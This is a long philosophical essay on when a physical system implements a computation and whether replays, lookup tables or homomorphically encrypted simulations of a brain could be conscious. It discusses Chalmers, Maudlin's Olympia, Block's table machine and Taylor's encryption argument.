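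To show that the rock runs this system, we would have to choose one region for *x* and another for *y*, perhaps its left and right halves. The rock would then have to meet eight requirements, one for each combination of *x*, *y* and *u*. For example, if the left half had been in a 0 state at noon, with the right half unchanged, both halves would have to have stayed at 0 as long as the input did. If the input at noon had been 1, both halves would have to have been at 0 a minute later. Clever labelling no longer helps, because the label for the left half has to depend on the left half alone.

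The requirements multiply quickly as the number of parts grows. A system with 300 two-valued parts has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a brain has far more than 300 parts.

A system can still meet Chalmers's definition through arbitrary labelling. He describes one in which every part stores a complete copy of what all the parts contained at the previous step, along with the input. Each part then carries enough information for us to give it whatever label we need. But with three parts, the system triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size. No real object could do this for long. Chalmers still thinks his definition should exclude such a system, and suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, though he leaves the details open.

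### What critics still dispute

The rule that each item must have its own region matters because, as Chalmers shows, without some such rule a combinatorial-state automaton is no harder to implement than a plain one. But he suspects that the rule is too strict. Computers with virtual memory move data to wherever there is free space and keep track of the address, so a computer simulating Alice might have no fixed region for any of her neurons. He suggests that such a computer could implement a more complicated automaton that has a suitable mathematical relation to Alice's.

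*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a result by Sutter and colleagues that, under minimal conditions, every artificial neural network implements every algorithm if nothing restricts the translation between the network's states and the algorithm's states. This holds even on definitions of implementation that require the right causal relations. Causal tests therefore need limits on the translation, and philosophers don't agree on what those limits should be.

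Kanai and Ma would count a group of physical states as a single computational state only if the grouping affects how the system responds when disturbed. This requirement excludes labels that exist only in an observer's code, but it doesn't by itself determine which level of detail matters for consciousness.

*Computational Implementation* (2016) treats physical realization as a basic concept instead of trying to define it, arguing that other important concepts, such as cause, person and knowledge, have also resisted definition. This avoids the counterexamples, but a basic concept is less helpful for unfamiliar cases like the pencil line.

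Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, accepts for the sake of argument that a good definition of implementation can exclude rocks, but he argues that the laws of nature would still allow one object to implement several complex automata at once, each of which might be enough for a mind. Chalmers had already accepted something similar. He would expect two minds if a computer ran two suitable programs at the same time, and he suggests assigning a mind to the pair of a system and an automaton. Shagrir thinks such cases undermine the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind. They are strange, but they damage that claim much less than a rock that had every mind would.

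Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only the claim that every open system implements the trace of a program over a limited time. Chalmers could agree with that. But if experience depends only on what actually happens in a system, the trace would be enough and the rock would be conscious. The next section discusses whether counterfactuals can matter to experience.

### Which of the six moments contain a run

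However these disputes are resolved, the pencil line doesn't run Alice, because its marks don't cause one another. By Putnam's method, we could label the moving atoms of the paper as running Alice, but we could do the same with a blank sheet, so the drawing would contribute nothing. The same is true of the chip at moment 5 while it only stores the data.

A computation can still run on paper, though. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols. Searle took this to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. Chalmers replies that the marks on paper and the man's work on them form a causal system distinct from the man's brain, and that we should expect a second mind to go with it. Whether or not he is right about the mind, the marks do have the required counterfactuals,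 since changing one would alter what the man writes later. If a clerk took the first state from the pencil line, then kept erasing and redrawing marks according to Alice's rule, the clerk would be running Alice on paper, though extremely slowly.

The decoder at moment 3 goes through transitions, but if it only reads a recorded trajectory, those transitions have the wrong counterfactuals, like those of the domino video. At moment 4, a computer that calculates each state from the previous one meets Chalmers's conditions for a run, if some version of his suggestion about virtual memory is acceptable. The living brain at moment 6 is also a run once it is active. So the first run on the list is the simulation at moment 4, unless the drawer computed the trajectory at moment 2 or the decoder computed it at moment 3.

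### Storms, sums and typewriters

Running a simulation of Alice's mind might still not produce a mind. Searle thought a computer could obviously simulate a brain, in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. But a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, so we may have no reason to expect a simulated brain to feel anything.

The usual reply is that simulation does reproduce some things. If we ask a laptop simulating a pocket calculator for six times eight, it actually does the multiplication and gives 48. A simulated chess player's move is a real chess move. Searle's own typewriter example supports this reply more than he intended. He wrote his lecture on a machine that simulated a typewriter, and he observed that nobody thinks word processors explain how typewriters work. Yet the text he wrote was real text. The simulation reproduced what a typewriter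 does for a writer without reproducing the ribbon or the hammers.

Multiplication is a pattern of steps, so anything that carries out those steps is multiplying. Wetness, however, depends on what water does to cloth and skin, and simulating the pattern of water's behavior doesn't make them wet. Kanai and Ma point out that simulated water can behave like water within the simulation, where it might dissolve simulated salt or keep a simulated body afloat. But that doesn't establish whether the simulated body feels wet.

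Searle has a good answer to the calculator example. On his view, the laptop's 48 is a number only because someone reads it as one. If so, the example shows only that simulation can reproduce things that depend on an observer, whereas a toothache hurts even if nobody else knows about it. This defeats the quick argument that simulating a mind must produce a real one because simulating a calculator produces real sums. But it doesn't show that simulating a mind, like simulating a storm, fails to produce a real one, because the pattern of voltages in the laptop exists without a reader, and experience might consist of some such pattern.

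### What would decide the matter

Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must name a relevant causal and computational structure that it lacks, but this is too strong as a general demand. Their main result assumes that consciousness depends on a system's organization, and they accept that a digital simulation may not be conscious if consciousness depends on chemistry or electromagnetic fields instead. Someone who holds that view can say that the simulation lacks the right chemistry or fields, without naming any missing computational structure.

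The disagreement is about the thesis that the right kind of computational structure is enough for a mind. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, also by Chalmers, calls this thesis computational sufficiency. In his paper on rocks, he calls the problem of implementation the easy half of the story and says only that it is "not implausible" that minds arise from causal organization.

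Scientists can investigate parts of the question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) divides computational functionalism into several claims that one could reject separately. One is that a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis holds for the brain, which means roughly that a computer could in principle calculate whatever the brain does. If that is false, a digital simulation of Alice wouldn't even have the right pattern.

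The most direct test would be to keep the pattern and change the material. Surgeons might replace Alice's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Her experience would survive the operation if experience depends only on the pattern, as multiplication does, but it might fade or disappear if experience depends on the material, as wetness does. Alice's reports couldn't show which had happened, because the devices would preserve her speech and she would say that her toothache still hurt in either case.

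If her reports changed, that would mean the devices had left out something the neurons did, perhaps through their chemistry or electric fields, and the engineers would have to copy the brain in more detail. We might learn from this how detailed a simulation has to be. But once the reports matched, we couldn't learn from further reports whether she still felt anything.

Evidence from ordinary brains has a different limitation. If researchers found that anaesthetics remove consciousness exactly when they disrupt a certain pattern of activity, that would be a reason to think the pattern is necessary for consciousness. It wouldn't show that the pattern is sufficient, because the pattern has occurred in living tissue in every human who has reported an experience, and the tissue might be necessary too.

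## Replays, lookup tables and events that never happen

Chalmers answers Putnam's rock by requiring that an object would also have behaved correctly in situations that never arise. This keeps rocks from having minds, but it also means that whether Alice has a toothache at noon depends partly on what her brain would have done if the telephone had rung, which seems odd. A test of whether experience could depend on such things would keep everything that happens in a system the same and change only what would have happened in other situations. Philosophers and neuroscientists have worked out several ways of doing this, at least in theory.

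### Five cells in a ring

Five cells form a ring, so the first and last are neighbours. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and at every step it becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they match. Starting from 00100, the ring changes to 01010 and then to 10001. A replay shows the same three states but reads them from a file instead of computing them.

Now suppose someone reaches in after the second line and flips the first cell, so that 01010 becomes 11010.

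| | Run | Replay | Run with the flip | Replay with the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 00100 | 00100 | 00100 | 00100 |
| Line 2 | 01010 | 01010 | 11010 | 11010 |
| Line 3 | 10001 | 10001 | 11000 | 10001 |

In the run, the flip changes the second and fifth cells, which are the neighbours of the first. In the replay it affects nothing, because the third line was already in the file.

If nobody touches the ring, the run and the replay match in every cell. But the actual causes still differ, since the neighbours set each new cell in the run and the file sets it in the replay. So someone who denies that a replay could be conscious can argue that no state in it produces the next one, without appealing to counterfactuals.

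### Playing a brain back to itself

In 2022 the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum, in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagined the same comparison in a living brain. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every impulse in every neuron of her brain. The equipment later plays the recording back into the same neurons using *voltage clamps*, standard laboratory devices that measure the voltage across a neuron's membrane and inject the current needed to hold it at a chosen value. Each neuron fires exactly when it did before, including those that move her finger, so she presses the button again. But the neurons no longer make one another fire, because the clamps control each neuron's voltage.

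Nobody can record and play back the activity of a whole brain. The largest electrode array the essay mentions had 65,536 channels, while a human brain has tens of billions of neurons. But researchers have done it at a single connection, where they recorded an impulse in a squid's giant nerve cell, played it back, and got almost exactly the same response in the next cell.

Does the participant see green during the replay? Her button press is not evidence, because the clamps would produce it either way. If she doesn't see green, the same firing in the same neurons has come with an experience on one occasion and without it on another. If she does, the experimenters can switch off every synapse in her brain without changing the firing, since the clamps had already overridden the synapses. A surgeon can then cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive and move it away from the rest of her brain while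 it still fires on schedule. Anyone who has said yes so far has no obvious point at which to change their answer, even if the surgeon goes on cutting until the neurons are scattered one by one. Arnold Zuboff told a similar story decades earlier, in which the neurons end up spread across the universe.

Theories of consciousness disagree about the point at which her experience would end. If it depends on the brain's electromagnetic field, it could last until the surgeon changes the brain's shape. According to integrated information theory, she loses it as soon as the replay starts, because clamped neurons can't affect one another. Gidon and colleagues estimate that several other theories don't rule out that a scattered brain could be conscious. One is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems.

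The essay is probably wrong about global workspace theory. A signal is broadcast only if it affects the systems that receive it, and under the clamps it has no effect on them. The essay asks whether adding a causal requirement would be ad hoc. It wouldn't be for a functionalist, because functionalists defined mental states by their causes and effects long before anyone proposed this experiment.

The essay also compares the brain with the heart. If someone replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, it would still pump blood, so why should a replay work for the heart and fail for the brain? One possible reason is that pumping is an effect on blood, which any push of the right strength will produce. Multiplying is different, because a device that replays the display of the calculator in the previous section shows 48 without multiplying anything. The comparison helps only if experience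 is more like pumping than like multiplying, and the essay gives no independent reason to think so.

### A device that does nothing

So far, someone who denies that the replay is conscious can rely on actual events alone, because the neurons no longer cause one another's impulses. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, describe a case where that reason is no longer available. They simulated a visual system with five model neurons and two input nodes, which stand for the relay between the eye and the visual cortex. Each neuron receives signals from three of the others. Green light turns on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Light of any other colour turns on at most one node, and one node is enough to fire only one neuron.

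The researchers recorded the voltages under green light and played them back by two methods. The first overwrote each neuron's voltage with the recorded value, regardless of what the neuron was doing. The second used a simulated voltage clamp, which injected current only when a neuron departed from the recording. With no light, the clamp replaced the missing input, and the current it injected into one neuron was identical to what the green light would have supplied. With red light, it supplied only the part of the node that was off. With green light, the neurons already matched the recording, so the clamp injected no current.

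The same thing can happen on the ring. A supervisor could hold the list 00100, 01010, 10001 and correct any cell that departs from it. If nobody interferes, each cell is set by its neighbours according to the rule, and the supervisor corrects nothing. But if someone had flipped a cell in the second line, the supervisor would have flipped it back, and the third line would still have been 10001. The supervisor therefore rules out every alternative without changing any cell. Gidon, Aru and Larkum call a device like this a counterfactual eraser.

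Functionalists face a dilemma. If experience depends on counterfactuals, switching on a clamp that injects nothing can weaken or end the experience of green, even though every neuron fires as before and the neurons still drive one another. If experience doesn't depend on counterfactuals, a fixed sequence of states is enough for it, and Putnam's rock goes through such a sequence.

If the subject wore glasses that turned all light green, her cortex would never receive the signals for red, but it could still respond to them if they arrived. A functionalist has no reason to think the glasses would change her experience of green. The clamp is different because it removes the cortex's own ability to respond.

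The simulation isn't evidence about experience. Nobody thinks that five model neurons see green, and anyone who understands a clamp could have predicted that it would inject no current. In living tissue, the clamp might never be completely inactive, because neurons are noisy. Their voltages wouldn't repeat exactly when the green light came on again, so the clamp would always inject some current to correct them. But a digital computer can repeat a simulation exactly, so the problem does arise for the simulated person at moment 4.

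A functionalist might object that the neurons no longer drive one another once the clamp is on. On a simple view, one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first, and with the clamp on, each impulse would have happened anyway. The three researchers say they rely on a different, mechanistic view of causation. They are right to avoid the simple view, which gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. If a gunman kills someone whom an accomplice would have shot had he missed, the gunman's shot is still the cause of death.

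Harry Frankfurt made a similar point about responsibility in 1969. In his example, Jones has decided to commit an immoral act, and a device in his brain will force him to do it if he changes his mind. He doesn't, so the device stays inactive, and Frankfurt holds him responsible. In the same way, neurons under an idle clamp seem to cause one another's impulses. A functionalist who appeals to actual causes can therefore say that the subject goes on seeing green, but can't also define a causal role by the counterfactuals that the clamp removes.

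### Olympia

The idle clamp removes alternatives from a process that is working normally. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already described the reverse, a machine whose idle parts add alternatives to a replay. He used it to show that three claims conflict:

- Running a certain program on certain data is enough for a certain experience, such as a toothache.
- Nothing has an experience unless it is carrying out a computation, and the computation isn't trivial.
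- Two systems that go through the same physical activity over a period have the same experience during that period. An inert object that never interacts with a system therefore can't change what the system experiences.

Maudlin calls the claim about physical activity the supervenience thesis. He finds it very plausible because a toothache happens at a particular time and is complete while it lasts, but he doesn't think the thesis is true by definition.

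His construction starts with a computer called Klara, which runs the toothache program. Klara could be made of anything, but Maudlin pictures clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its memory is a row of water troughs, full for 1 and empty for 0. At each step, the machine checks one trough, then fills it, empties it or leaves it alone. It then changes its internal state and moves to another trough. This makes Klara a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

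Maudlin takes one run and rearranges the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them. If she visits a trough twice, he puts a second trough at the later place and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. He then replaces Klara with an arm that carries a hose along the row. The hose fills each trough that Klara would have filled, and the arm knocks a rod to open the drain of each one she would have emptied. The water levels change just as they did in Klara's run, but the arm only replays that run, since it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. Maudlin argues that no computationalist could accept that such a machine has a toothache.

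Maudlin then adds the idle parts. Each trough gets a float, fixed at the level the water should have when the arm arrives, and a complete copy of Klara. A block of wood between the copy's gears holds it in the state Klara would have reached by that step, and a chain joins the block to the float. As the arm passes, it releases the float. If the trough held the wrong amount of water, the float would move, the chain would pull out the block, and that copy of Klara would take over while another chain stopped the arm. A final copy waits at the end of the row to carry on. He calls the whole machine Olympia.

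Olympia would do what the program requires whatever the troughs contained, so she satisfies all its counterfactuals and is running it. But with the original water levels, no float moves and no chain tightens, so the copies of Klara stay still while the arm travels along the row.

If running the program is enough for a toothache, Olympia has one. If experience depends only on activity, she would still have the toothache after someone removed the motionless copies. But without the copies, only the arm is left, and it isn't computing anything of interest.

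Removing so much clockwork may seem a large physical change, so Maudlin also offers small ones. Someone could hang a thin strip of metal between the gears of each frozen copy without it touching anything. If a block came out, the gears would jam on the strip, so the counterfactuals no longer hold and the toothache should disappear. Or the chains might slowly rust while Olympia repeats the run. Once they are too weak to pull out a block, her runs should be painless, although the arm moves exactly as before.

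One reply is that a difference in counterfactuals is itself a difference in physical activity. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. If someone removes a pin that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path from the same causes, even though a harder push would now send it somewhere else.

He also gives an example with an ordinary brain. Suppose recordings show the same neurons firing in the same pattern on two occasions. A neuroscientist would conclude that the person had the same experience both times. A computationalist must first ask whether anyone cut an unused connection in between. They could answer that cutting one connection changes the program very little, but cutting enough unused connections would change it a great deal.

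Giving up the supervenience thesis also weakens a familiar argument for silicon minds. People who imagine replacing neurons with chips often ask how the material could matter if the signals stay the same. That question is less persuasive if you accept that a strip of metal can end a toothache even when nothing touches it.

### Replies to Olympia

Maudlin thinks that having the right program might still be necessary for a mind, as long as the activity itself supports the program's counterfactuals, so he doesn't conclude that counterfactuals are irrelevant. Several replies add a similar requirement about counterfactuals to the definition of computation, so that Olympia doesn't count as running the program.

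Eric Barnes argued in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) that the input to a computation must be an active cause of what the machine does. Klara checks a trough and acts on what she finds, but nothing in the troughs makes Olympia's arm do what it does. The water in a full trough does hold up the float and so keeps the chain slack, but this only prevents an interruption. In the idle clamp, the green light does drive the neurons, so Barnes's condition gives no reason to deny that they are computing. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, also thinks a computational theory can survive, and accuses Maudlin of misunderstanding the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations.

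Colin Klein proposed in 2008 that computational activity depends on the dispositions of the material that carries it out, so extra structure around that material isn't needed. A glass vase packed in a box of foam wouldn't break if someone dropped the box, but the glass is still brittle. Similarly, an idle clamp changes what would happen to the neurons without changing their own dispositions, so on this view the subject should go on seeing green. Olympia's arm has no disposition to respond to the water, and putting copies of Klara behind it doesn't give it one.

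This reply handles both puzzles more naturally than the others do, but it is incomplete. Whether one neuron can affect another depends on the connections between them as well as on the neurons, so someone still has to decide which connections belong to the active material and which are extra structure.

Campero and colleagues report another of Klein's points, which supports Maudlin's emphasis on activity. Anaesthetics presumably work by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This is plausible but hard to test, because a drug in the bloodstream reaches silent neurons as well as active ones.

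Supporters of integrated information theory can reject the supervenience thesis directly, because on their theory experience depends on what the parts of a system can do to one another, even when those parts are idle. *Does neural computation feel like something?* notes that, by the theory's measure, a brain could be highly conscious while all its neurons were silent, provided that they could still affect one another. An idle clamp would greatly reduce consciousness because it takes this ability away. Computationalists can't use this reply, though, because on the theory running a program isn't enough for experience.

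Kanai and Ma try to exclude both replays and idle additions with a single condition. They require the parts that support a system's counterfactuals to be *load-bearing*, meaning that these parts also help produce what actually happens. In their two-part system from the previous section, the component that stores *y* is load-bearing. Changing it would change what follows, and the system reads and rewrites it at every step of the actual run. A replay fails the condition because changing one displayed value has no effect on the next. Olympia fails because the copies of Klara support the counterfactuals without contributing to the run. (The paper names the arm as Olympia's idle part, but in Maudlin's machine the arm is what moves. The argument still works if it refers to the copies.)

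Ordinary programs contain instructions for inputs that never arrive, and ordinary brains contain neurons that stay silent throughout a given experience. If none of these are load-bearing, the condition excludes structure that a functionalist would want to keep. Kanai and Ma could say that an idle part counts if it belongs to a larger component that is active, but they would then need to explain why the copies of Klara don't belong to a larger component that includes the arm.

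It is also unclear what the condition implies about the idle clamp, which only removes alternatives. If the clamp lies outside the system because it is idle, the neurons still have the right structure. But if someone tests that structure by changing one neuron and watching the others, the clamp will undo the change, and the neurons will fail the test.

### Minds made of tables

A lookup table can have the counterfactuals that a replay lacks, because it stores an answer for every situation. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that holds typed conversations in this way. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line.

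The machine could pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence it showed belonged to its programmers. He used it to argue that intelligence depends on more than behaviour. The case against the machine having any experience seems at least as good as the case against its being intelligent.

Douglas Hofstadter's book of Einstein's brain, from the 2012 discussion, has a page of numbers for each neuron and no finished replies, so it is not a table of this kind. Its reader does the same kind of work as the clerk who redraws marks according to Alice's rule. A functionalist who accepts that a mind could run on paper should accept one here too. That mind would begin when the reader started calculating, not when the book was made.

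A puzzle on LessWrong starts with a working emulation of a brain and replaces parts of it with truth tables, then with larger and larger tables, until a single lookup table does everything. If the emulation is conscious and the final table isn't, experience must fade or stop somewhere along the way.

The ring can go through the same series. First, each cell could use a table with four lines, one for each combination of its neighbours' values. This makes no important difference, since such a table is an ordinary way of defining exclusive-or. Next, one table could cover the whole ring, with 32 lines such as "00100 leads to 01010". Updating the five cells from this table still satisfies all the counterfactuals. For example, if the second line of the run were changed to 11010, the table would correctly give 11000 as the next line. The five cells are still separate, and their new values still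 depend on their old ones in the right way, so this appears to meet Chalmers's conditions for a run.

A table that covers several steps at once changes more, because it skips the states in between. Which states it skips matters more than how large it is. Applying the rule twice gives each cell the exclusive-or of the two cells two places away, so a table could lead straight from 00100 to 10001. The result is correct, but the ring is never in the state 01010. A table that advanced a simulated person an hour at a time would likewise skip everything in between. If she would have had a headache during that hour, none of the states that might have been the headache would occur. Block's machine skips even more, since it produces what a person would say without any of the states that would have led her to say it.

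Kanai and Ma reach a similar conclusion about their two-part system. A table of its outputs has no component that plays the role of *y*, so nobody can change *y* and observe the consequences. They accept that a table would qualify if its physical organization responded to such changes as the original does, but say that it would then no longer be a mere table. They also consider an *unfolded* version, which uses new components for every step. Unfolding three lines of the ring would take fifteen cells instead of five. An unfolded system gives the same outputs as the original for inputs up to a fixed length, but no component lasts from one step to the next. Kanai and Ma leave open whether consciousness requires components that last.

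Nobody could build the tables in the LessWrong puzzle. If a neuron has a thousand inputs and each is either on or off, its table needs 2<sup>1000</sup> lines, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. The replacement would fail at the first neuron, but the puzzle is still useful for finding out what a theory of consciousness implies.

Suppose someone did have a complete table of Alice's conversations. The obvious way to compile it would be to run Alice through every possible conversation and record her replies. If running her is enough to produce experience, compiling the table would involve an enormous amount of it, most of it in conversations nobody would ever look up. Consulting the table would only involve searching it, so someone who thought they were talking to Alice would be reading a transcript of a conversation she had already had.

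A table of Alice's states would be different. Someone compiles the ring's table by applying the rule once to each of the 32 states, in any order. Compiling Alice's table would likewise mean taking one small step from every state she could be in, without following any of her lives from beginning to end. Her states would occur in their proper order only when someone consulted the table, so any experience lasting more than one step, if there is any, would occur then.

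Alice might also have no experience at either stage. Block's programmers might make up the conversations themselves, or the table might come about by chance. Then neither producing the table nor looking up her replies would involve running Alice.

### Which views let a replay start a mind

A replay could take place in a living brain or on a computer, and the difference matters. The table shows which views would allow experience in three of the cases.

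| What experience requires | Recording overwrites a living brain | Clamp is on but injects nothing | Computer reads states off the pencil line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right states in the right order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The right neurons firing, whatever makes them fire | Yes | Yes | No |
| The right electromagnetic field in the brain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parts that actually cause one another's changes | No | Yes | No |
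| A whole set-up with the right counterfactuals | No | No | No |
| The cause-effect structure of integrated information theory | No | No, or much less | No |

At moment 4, a computer that only reads states off the pencil line has no neurons and no brain-like field, and none of the states it shows produces the next. A mind could begin there only if having the right states in the right order were enough for a mind. Anyone who accepts this can no longer use Chalmers's defence against the rock. They also have to explain why the mind didn't begin at moment 1, when the same states were already on the paper in the same order. They might say that experience takes time and the paper doesn't change. In that case, pulling the paper past a narrow window, so that one state shows at a time, should be enough for a mind to begin.

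A replay in living neurons is a more serious candidate. Suppose the engineer at moment 6 builds the biological brain but, instead of letting it work by itself, uses clamps to make its neurons replay the recorded life. Someone who ties experience to neural firing or to electromagnetic fields should say the person is there once the relevant neurons start firing. Someone who thinks the neurons must cause one another's impulses should say nobody is there until the engineer switches the clamps off, even if the body has been walking and talking for years.

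## Encrypted and reversed simulations

An encrypted simulation is nearly the opposite of a replay. The computer calculates each of Alice's states from the one before, but nobody can recognise any of them without a key. Modern cryptography makes it possible for a computer to run a simulated mind without decrypting it. The pencil-line story can suggest otherwise, because a device decodes the line at moment 3 before a computer simulates the person at moment 4.

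### Computing on numbers nobody can read

RSA, a cipher from the 1970s, gives a simple example. In its textbook form, with very small numbers, anyone can encrypt a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. So 2 becomes 8, and 3 becomes 27. A helper who sees only 8 and 27 can multiply the original numbers without decrypting them. The helper multiplies 8 by 27 to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 18 after division by 33. The owner of the private key decrypts 18 by raising it to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder, which gives 6, the product of 2 and 3.

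This works because 2<sup>3</sup> × 3<sup>3</sup> = 6<sup>3</sup>. Addition fails, since 8 + 27 leaves a remainder of 2, which decrypts to 29 and not to 5. (The number 33 is also far too small to hide anything, because anyone who splits it into 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits.)

*Fully homomorphic encryption* allows both addition and multiplication on encrypted data, any number of times. For single bits, multiplication is "and", while addition without carrying is exclusive-or. These two operations and a constant 1 are enough to build any digital circuit. Craig Gentry published the first such scheme in 2009. *Representation biases* (2025) explains that every step of the encrypted computation produces new encrypted data, which would decrypt to whatever the original computation contained at that step.

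Autumn Russell, whose thought experiment about an encrypted AI appears in the post *contra scott alexander (?)*, estimates that the method makes a simulation about a thousand times slower. If a plain simulation takes an hour of host time to produce one second of Alice's life, the encrypted version would take about six weeks.

### A key in another galaxy

In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson describes a case he credits to his former student Andy Drucker. A computer runs an encrypted simulation of your brain, and the only decryption key is in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. Is it producing your consciousness?

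The encrypted computer seems to meet Chalmers's conditions for a run. Suppose the scheme encrypts each bit separately, so that the data for each of Alice's neurons can be stored separately in memory. If someone replaced the encrypted signal from her eyes with a different one, her later states would change as they would in an unencrypted simulation. One key gives the right labels for every part of memory at every step, including steps that would happen only if the input were different, whereas Putnam had to fit his labels to whatever the rock happened to do.

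The key also adds very little to the description of Alice, since even a billion-bit key would be about a five-hundred-thousandth of the size of the data describing her synaptic strengths. Aaronson's own test for equivalent computations gives a less definite result, because a translator far too weak to simulate Alice can read her states if it has the key, but even a very powerful one fails without it.

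Russell asks what an encrypted mind would experience, given that all its inputs look like noise, and whether it would feel like a permanent seizure. But the inputs look like noise only to an outsider. Alice's simulated visual system receives encrypted input from a kitchen and processes it correctly, so if she sees anything, she should see a kitchen. A comment collected in *celene's thoughts on consciousness* similarly says that language models receive patterns of voltage as input but don't need to have any sense of the voltages.

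### Taylor's argument

Jessica Taylor's October 2025 post *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* uses Drucker's case to argue against a strict form of physicalism. She assumes that each physical state of the universe corresponds to exactly one state of the minds in it, and that some homomorphic encryption scheme could withstand attack by any physically possible computer. She also assumes that a digital computer can be conscious, partly because of the fading-qualia argument about gradually replacing a brain.

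Taylor first considers a case in which the decryption key is close by. A company employs simulated people and encrypts them while they work, hoping to get the work done without anyone experiencing it. The company then decrypts the results, which might even include papers about consciousness. Taylor doubts that encryption could have removed the experience. She compares encryption to a virtual machine, an extra layer of software between a program and the hardware.

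The finished work alone doesn't show that anyone experienced anything, since Block's table of conversations would also produce good answers. The comparison with a virtual machine is more persuasive. Ordinary computers already have several layers of translation between a program and the voltages that carry it out, so anyone who thinks a plain digital Alice is conscious already accepts some layers and should explain why this one is a problem. Supporters of integrated information theory can reject the argument at an earlier step, because they deny that the plain digital Alice is conscious.

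Taylor then moves the key away a centimetre at a time, until it is a light-year from the computer. It would be odd if one of those centimetres ended Alice's experience and moving the key back restored it. Arguments by small steps are often unreliable, since removing one grain at a time eventually gets rid of a heap of sand. This one is better than most because the computer never uses the private key, so the key's distance can't affect the calculation.

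Finally, someone destroys the key. If this changed Alice's experience in a way that affected her behaviour, it would send a signal faster than light. If it changed her experience without affecting her behaviour, she would be much like a zombie. Taylor also asks what would happen if someone later guessed the key. Alice's experience would have to stop when the key was destroyed and start again after the guess, with no difference in anything the computer did.

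A distant event can instantly change some facts about a person. A woman becomes a widow the moment her husband dies, even if he is far away and no signal has reached her. So it is coherent to say that being conscious depends on a distant key. But being a widow is a relation to somebody else, and a conscious experience such as a toothache doesn't seem to be a relation of that kind.

Kanai and Ma hold that a computational property relevant to consciousness must be intrinsic to the physical system. This appears to support Taylor, because a property that disappeared when someone destroyed an object in another galaxy would not be intrinsic. However, it is less clear that Alice's organisation is intrinsic to the encrypted computer. In a plain simulation, a 1 and a 0 differ by a measurable voltage. In the encrypted one, a vast number of different strings all stand for 1, and they have nothing in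 common that anyone could detect without the key. Belonging to this group affects which groups later strings belong to, but has no other recognisable effect until someone decrypts the output and, say, an android lifts its arm. A functionalist could require a mind's states to be simpler physical kinds than this. That requirement would exclude the encrypted Alice whether the key was near or far, so it is an objection to Taylor's first step. It also needs a standard of simplicity, which Chalmers chose to do without.

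Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different reason for denying that Alice is conscious, in a comment on a later post of Aaronson's. On her account, the universe runs the program "Alice" only if its physical history would have been different had the program given different outputs. Whether it would have been different depends on Alice's model of the world. Alice can't predict how her choices would affect the encrypted strings, so in her model the strings are practically random, and she shouldn't expect to experience anything inside the encryption unless she knows the key or can work it out. Kosoy said this should be rigorously provable within her theory, and gave an informal sketch. The result is strange in its own way, since telling Alice a number could determine whether she should expect to experience anything.

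### What an encrypted mind could know

Taylor concludes that if the encrypted Alice is conscious and nobody has the key, there are facts about her mind that nobody could efficiently work out from the physical facts. A method is efficient in this technical sense if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every possible key isn't efficient, because each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys.

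Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes a thought experiment by the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key that encrypted them, but not the private key. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the resulting program with the public key, and lets the encrypted program read the encrypted emails. If there is experience inside the encryption, Alice now reads the emails in plain text, although nobody outside could decrypt them before the end of the universe. She can't efficiently bring the contents back to the outside world, because that would break the cipher.

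Aaronson presents Gottesman's case as an argument that a claim leads to an absurd result. The claim was that a simulated observer who falls into a simulated black hole could see the answer to a problem too hard for any quantum computer, and so refute a standard conjecture about the limits of physical computation. Aaronson suspects that few people would count the encrypted Alice as a refutation, since the only physical process is an ordinary computation. Whether anyone has read the emails depends on what counts as Alice, which he regards as a question for the philosophy of mind.

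### Does this refute physicalism?

Taylor sees three ways to make sense of these hidden mental facts:

- Nothing in reality makes them efficient to work out. She calls this "mind exceeds reality".
- Reality contains more computing power than physics does, perhaps because our universe is a simulation inside a more powerful one.
- Reality contains more information than physics does, including facts about minds that a description of the particles leaves out.

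She finds the first option the least intuitive, though not clearly wrong, and provisionally accepts that one of the other two is true. Either would make strict physicalism false, because reality would include more than the physics of our universe.

Physicalism requires only that the physical facts fix the mental facts, not that anyone could work out the mental facts quickly. The number 33 fixes its prime factors, 3 and 11, and a six-hundred-digit number fixes its prime factors in the same way, even if nobody knows how to find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. The difficulty of finding them doesn't mean that anything besides the number determines them. The encrypted Alice is similar. In a public-key scheme that always decrypts correctly, the public key and the encrypted data together allow only one message, which someone with unlimited time could find by trying every private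 key. Taylor's own first assumption, that each physical state goes with exactly one mental state, already implies that the physical facts settle everything about Alice's mind.

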